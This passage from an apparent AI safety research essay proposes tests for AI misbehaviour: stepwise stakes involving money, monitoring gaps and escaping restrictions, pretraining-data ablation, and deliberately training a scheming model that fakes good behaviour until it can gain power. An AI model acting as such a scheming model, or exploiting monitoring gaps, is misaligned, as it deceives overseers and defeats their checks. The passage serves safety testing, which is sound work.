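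A more informative test would therefore vary the features of a decisive situation one at a time, with stakes low enough that developers could tolerate a loss. They could give a system real but limited access to money, real gaps in monitoring or a real chance of avoiding a restriction, and increase each in steps. If misbehaviour rose with the stakes, that would be a serious warning. If it stayed at zero, the result would be reassuring up to the highest level tested, but a system that misbehaves only when its chance of permanent success is above 65% would still pass.

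Researchers could test the coverage argument as Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested CLIP, by removing a domain from the pretraining data. They could remove all text about one kind of temptation, such as finding someone else's password, train the model to behave well in other situations, and test it on the missing one. Comparing it with a model pretrained with that text included would show how much coverage contributes to good behaviour. Tice and colleagues took a step towards this with their filtered model, but they removed most discussion of AI at once and tested the model with hypothetical questions.

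Developers can also check their methods on models with known flaws. Carlsmith suggests deliberately training models to scheme, meaning to fake good behaviour while they wait for a chance to gain power. One team could train a model to misbehave only when its chance of success was high, and a second team could look for the flaw. If the second team failed to find it, developers would learn that their tests miss this kind of model. Finding it would be weaker evidence that the tests work, because a deliberate flaw may be easier to find than one that arose unintentionally in training.
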